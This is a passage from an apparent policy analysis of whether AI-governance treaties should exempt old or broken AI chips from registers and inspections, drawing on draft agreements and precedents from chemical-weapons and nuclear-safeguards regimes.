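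Treaty thresholds would have to fall at the same rate. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that prohibit training runs above limits between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. To keep covering the same capability at a = 3, a limit of 10^27 FLOP would have to drop to 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP after three years. The hidden H100s could reach the original limit in about ten months and the lower one in about two weeks.

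The model also assumes that failed chips stay broken. An owner who can repair some of them has a lower effective f, but this would not change the results much because f has little effect on them.

Uneven quality probably matters more. A real untraced stock would mix several generations of chips, some with partial faults. In ordinary training, each step takes as long as the slowest chip needs, so a mixed cluster can deliver less computing power than its total in H100-equivalents suggests. The owner could instead reserve the best chips for training and run finished models on the rest, but then only part of the stock would be used for training.

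Secret new supply would undermine the calculation most directly. With f = 9%, a violator could maintain a stock of 100,000 H100s indefinitely by adding 9,000 a year. Those 9,000 chips would provide less than 2% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert factory for advanced AI chips infeasible for now, so theft or smuggling from the monitored supply would be more likely. If a few thousand new chips leak each year, the hidden stock as a whole stops ageing, and a rule based on chip age no longer describes what the violator has.

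## How treaty proposals and earlier arms control treat old or broken items

A rule exempting old chips would depart from the existing proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies in eight proposals into categories, and no category exempts a chip because of its age. Seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations. Two include no method of finding undeclared chips, so an untraced chip would stay untraced under them regardless of its age.

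### Registering chips that already exist

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie imagine that new AI chips will carry a tamper-resistant processor that can prove what the chip has been doing. Older chips lack this processor, so they propose a "census" of older chips, based on chip makers' records and any government registries. Owners would send some of these chips back for retrofitting. Inspectors would visit a random sample of the rest to check that the registered owner still had them and was not running them in an undeclared cluster.

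Aarne and Petrie expect the census to find the great majority of chips, because a few companies own most of them. They expect it to miss some, since a government could press companies to falsify their records. They would accept an uncounted remainder "comparable to other marginal sources of compute, such as consumer chips".

Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming processors have the same computing power as 33 H100s. Searching for the last 33 H100s in a country makes little sense if anyone there can buy 100 gaming cards. But the comparison holds only if the missing chips are scattered. If one government held 100,000 of them, they would be far more useful than the same computing power spread among people who play games.

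Baker and colleagues also note that a small fraction of the world's computing power could fall within verification's margin of error. If inspectors could account for 99% of a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, they might still miss 500,000. The problem gets worse as the world stock grows, because a hidden stock of fixed size takes up less of that margin and becomes harder to notice.

Scher and Thiergart observe that new chips would take "over a year to saturate the compute stock", meaning to become a large fraction of the total. This fits the recent growth in sales, at which chips less than a year old provide about 60% of computing power. Scher and Thiergart present the delay as a drawback of relying on new chips with built-in monitoring, which would also take at least two years to develop. Until such chips dominate, inspectors would have to visit data centres and count the existing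 ones. They recommend that governments start tracking existing chips early, including any H100s that change hands.

Old chips can be harder to monitor even after inspectors find them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that these chips lack built-in security, so inspectors would have to rely on outside measurements, such as power use and network traffic. It is unclear whether these measurements would work in every case. If they failed, inspectors could still have the chips switched off.

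### When a chip leaves the register

Shavit says a directory of chip owners must be "kept up-to-date, e.g., when chips are resold or damaged". Inspectors would test the directory by asking to see randomly chosen chips. If an owner reported that many chips were lost or destroyed beyond recognition, governments could investigate whether the report was true.

This would catch a sudden, implausible loss, but chips normally fail a few at a time. Suppose 2% of a country's million registered chips fail in a year. If the country reports 9%, the pessimistic rate derived from Meta's Llama 3 run, it can remove 70,000 working chips from the register without any single report looking unusual. That is several times the 9,000 new chips a year needed to keep a hidden stock of 100,000 H100s at full strength.

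The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues says broken, defective and surplus chips "continue to be treated as functional chips" until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without oversight, and they need permission to salvage or sell the parts. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them and runs them in an unmonitored facility. Aarne and Petrie also propose sending failed chips to a trusted facility for destruction.

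Certified destruction also protects limits on new production. The draft allows the parties to cap annual output at a level that permits "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion". If a reported failure entitles the owner to a replacement, an owner who files a false report ends up with a new monitored chip and an old hidden one. Requiring a destruction certificate before supplying the replacement prevents this.

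Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes two ways to stop a party from keeping chips that it claims to have melted down. Inspectors and cameras could watch the destruction, or the parties could store chips for a set period before destroying them, so that the chips "would be unusable or obsolete by the time they are eliminated". Baker offers both as illustrations of possible verification methods, not as policy recommendations.

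The storage option is the weaker of the two because it depends on ageing. Most chips would probably survive a few years of good storage, and by then better algorithms would let them train stronger models. One advantage of a waiting period is that inspectors can watch the chips in the meantime, if the storage site is monitored.

### What the draft agreement covers

The draft by Scher and colleagues bases its main hardware limit on cluster size. Any set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough connections or work together on one job. Each party must find and register these clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. Smaller groups of chips can stay where they are, as long as nobody combines them into a larger cluster.

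Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long such a cluster would take to reach the training limits. Running at half its peak 8-bit speed, it would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, above which training requires approval, and two years to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of A100s with the same 16-bit speed would take twice as long, because A100s do not support 8-bit floating point.

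The draft has no exemption for age, and its memory limit restricts some old chips more than their speed would suggest. The limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s. Seventeen 80-gigabyte A100s exceed it, although they are only about as fast as five H100s. If the draft limited only computing power, an owner could keep 50 A100s in an unmonitored building. The 128 second-hand V100s that Cao and colleagues assembled would still be covered, because their computing power equals that of 16.2 H100s.

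Scher and colleagues also answer the objection that new production will soon far exceed the existing stock. They reply that risk comes from "the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their proportion" in the total.

Yet in their notes on chip production, they write that the life cycle of AI chips is "typically only a few years", and they use this to justify stricter rules for selling chip-making machines than for selling chips. The parties would normally approve chip sales to one another, but machine sales would need the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China. The concern is that a country might join the agreement, import what it wants and then withdraw. Imported chips would lose value as they aged, while an imported production line could keep making new ones.

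That argument holds as long as a factory adds to a country's computing power for longer than a shipment of chips does. It would hold even if old chips never became harmless, so it doesn't support exempting them. The rule on broken chips addresses a different danger, that a working chip might be removed from the register by mistake or through fraud.

The short lifespan of chips is open to doubt even as a reason for freer chip sales, since the failure records suggest that most chips would still work well after a few years. But the draft does not rely on ageing alone. It requires a country that withdraws to give 12 months' notice and either hand over its covered clusters or permanently disable them, whatever their age.

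Age could still affect which chips inspectors find. Scher and colleagues expect investigators to rely heavily on sales records from "the previous few years". Chips sold earlier would be subject to the same rules but less likely to appear in those records, particularly if they had been resold. Inspectors would start with the largest clusters, aiming to register those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Registering the remaining clusters above the limit of 16 could take up to two years.

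### Old chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, classifies all chemical weapons produced before 1925 as old. Those produced between 1925 and 1946 also count as old if they have deteriorated so much that they can no longer be used as chemical weapons. Weapons produced after 1946 do not qualify, whatever their condition.

Governments must still declare weapons in both groups, reporting their location, type, quantity and condition as far as they can. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons then check whether the weapons meet the definition. If they confirm that a weapon predates 1925, the government can dispose of it as toxic waste under national law. The government must still destroy a deteriorated weapon from the later period under the Convention's rules, although the organisation's Executive Council can relax the deadline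 and the order of destruction.

The Convention has one exemption that depends on a date and needs no inspection. A government may choose not to declare weapons buried on its territory before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985. These weapons are hard to retrieve, and a buried weapon loses its exemption when somebody digs it up. A cluster of A100s in an undeclared building is ready to use, so this is a poor precedent for exempting it.

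### When nuclear safeguards end

Countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the agency's model agreement, safeguards on material end, regardless of its age, when the agency determines that it has been consumed, has been diluted until it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity, or has become "practicably irrecoverable".

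The model agreement also covers waste containing nuclear material that a country could recover but does not currently think worth recovering. The country and the agency discuss which safeguards are appropriate for this waste, so the checks may become lighter but do not automatically end. A working chip that is too expensive to run commercially is in a similar position.

At a country's request, the agency also exempts small quantities, up to a total of one kilogram of plutonium or a corresponding amount of enriched uranium for the whole country. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Safeguards apply again to exempt material if the country later stores or processes it together with safeguarded material.

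An equally strict allowance for chips would be very small. About 80 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform 10^24 FLOP in a year, so an eighth of that would allow each country ten H100-equivalents. Under a training cap of 10^26 FLOP, the allowance would be about 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, but a national limit would stop a country from accumulating unlimited exempt chips.

Except for buried and dumped weapons, both systems relax their requirements only after an inspecting body has made a finding about the item itself. The history of nuclear safeguards suggests why the initial declaration matters. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. But an earlier version of the system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close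 to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. If owners did not have to declare old chips, inspectors would know less about them than about other chips, and a violator could use them in secret more easily.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

Chemical weapons deteriorate in ways that chips may not. Shells corrode and their contents break down even if nobody touches them, and when the Convention took effect, a weapon had to be at least about 50 years old to count as old. A cut-off for chips might be only three to five years, and most chips would survive that long. Better algorithms can also make an unchanged chip more dangerous, but nothing similar happens to a corroded shell.

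Diluting enriched uranium changes the uranium itself, and reversing the process takes deliberate work. Making more chips "dilutes" an existing stock only by shrinking its share of the total, which leaves the chips in that stock unchanged. A shredded chip is the closest equivalent to nuclear material that is practicably irrecoverable. A broken chip might not count as irrecoverable, since its owner may be able to repair it.

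Chips are in some ways easier to account for than nuclear material, which often comes as powder or liquid, so inspectors have to measure it and accept some error. Inspectors can count chips exactly and, if the chips have unique identifiers, check whether a particular one is present or has been destroyed.

Chips are hard to register because there are so many and they change hands often. Companies own millions of them, use them every day and sell them when better ones arrive. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to destroy all their chemical weapons, so the inspectors' list would eventually shrink to zero. A chip register would have to keep up with a large legal trade, including resales of old chips unless an exemption removed those chips from the register.

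### Comparing four accounting rules

As an alternative to the three forms of cut-off rule, an agreement could require owners to register every chip in a cluster above the size limit but let inspectors check the old ones less often.

| Rule | Cost | What it misses | If production stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date, such as January 2023 | Somewhat cheaper than a full census | All chips made earlier | The exempt group shrinks as chips fail but keeps roughly the same share of the total |
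| Rolling five-year window | Falls as more chips become exempt | Larger numbers of chips each year | Every chip becomes exempt within five years |
| Performance threshold for each chip | Cheap to apply to known models | Large clusters of weak chips | Exempt chips can train better models as algorithms improve |
| Full census with lighter checks on old chips | Highest at the start | Chips that nobody declares or finds | The list only gets shorter, apart from newly discovered chips |

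The three exemptions would mainly reduce paperwork and the tracing of old sales. They would save less inspection work than they appear to, because inspectors would look for hidden clusters using signs such as cooling equipment and power consumption, which don't reveal when the chips were made. Inspectors would have to visit a suspicious building to learn that it contained only exempt chips. If they found a cluster, they would also have to check that every chip in it qualified, since an owner could mix new chips with old ones.

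A rolling window works worst if production stops. Suppose factories make no AI chips after the end of 2026, when the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents. By the end of 2031, a five-year window would exempt them all, though 31 million would still work if 9% failed each year, and 43 million if 3% did. A fixed date avoids exempting these working chips after the parties have halted production to limit computing power.

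A performance threshold for individual chips could exempt some old chips even when an owner has enough of them to match the chips it covers. The October 2023 version of American export controls used a main threshold of 4,800 on a scale that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each value. This threshold covers the A100, which scores 4,992, but not the V100, which scores 2,000, although 250 V100s are as fast as 100 A100s. The cluster limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by adding up the chips' performance.

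But any fixed limit becomes less strict as algorithms improve, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research. They warn that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centres would not be enough.

A full census costs more at first, but later checks on old chips could be fairly cheap. Aarne and Petrie use a simple sampling formula for tests of newly made chips, and it also works for a register. If inspectors check a random fraction p of the listed chips and n are missing, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

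1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a country registers a million old chips and inspectors ask to see 1,000 of them each year, or 0.1%. If the country has removed 5,000 chips, inspectors have a 99% chance of discovering this within a year. If it has removed 500, the chance is 39%. Inspectors could choose a larger sample for countries they trusted less.

Unused chips could stay in sealed racks. At 32 chips per rack, a million chips would need about 31,000 seals. Scher and colleagues quote the IAEA as having more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, so the task would be large but similar in scale to existing work. Sampling and seals work only for chips on the register, so they would not help inspectors find a stock that the owner had never declared.

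### The case for a narrower rule

A full census of old chips might take too long or overwhelm a new inspectorate. Many old chips belong to universities and small companies, and searching for all their clusters would take inspectors away from larger sites. If the parties only want to stay ahead of any violator, the moving-frontier argument supports accepting some uncounted old chips. Governments might also sign a limited agreement sooner, which would bring new chips under control before more of them went missing.

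Arms control offers some support for starting small. Baker found that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's declared nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not cover underground nuclear tests, because they were hard to detect. Leaving them out allowed the parties to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

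Better sensors later helped other countries detect underground tests, but an unregistered chip may become harder to trace over time because its owner can resell it, the seller can go out of business and the records can disappear. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the number of chips a violator needs. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as that number falls, finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail. Negotiators who exempt old chips at the start may therefore be unable to reverse that decision later, even with more inspectors.

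If inspectors are scarce, the size of a stockpile is a better guide than the age of its chips to where they should look first. Inspectors who started with the newest chips would check ten B200s before a thousand A100s in one building, even though the A100s have the computing power of about 315 H100s and the B200s only about 23.

Negotiators could also require owners to declare their old chips for the register when the agreement begins, but let inspectors leave most of the smaller sites until later. This would cost more than ignoring the chips, and dishonest owners might not comply. But it would preserve serial numbers and sales records while they were still available, and inspectors could extend their checks if old chips turned out to matter more than expected.
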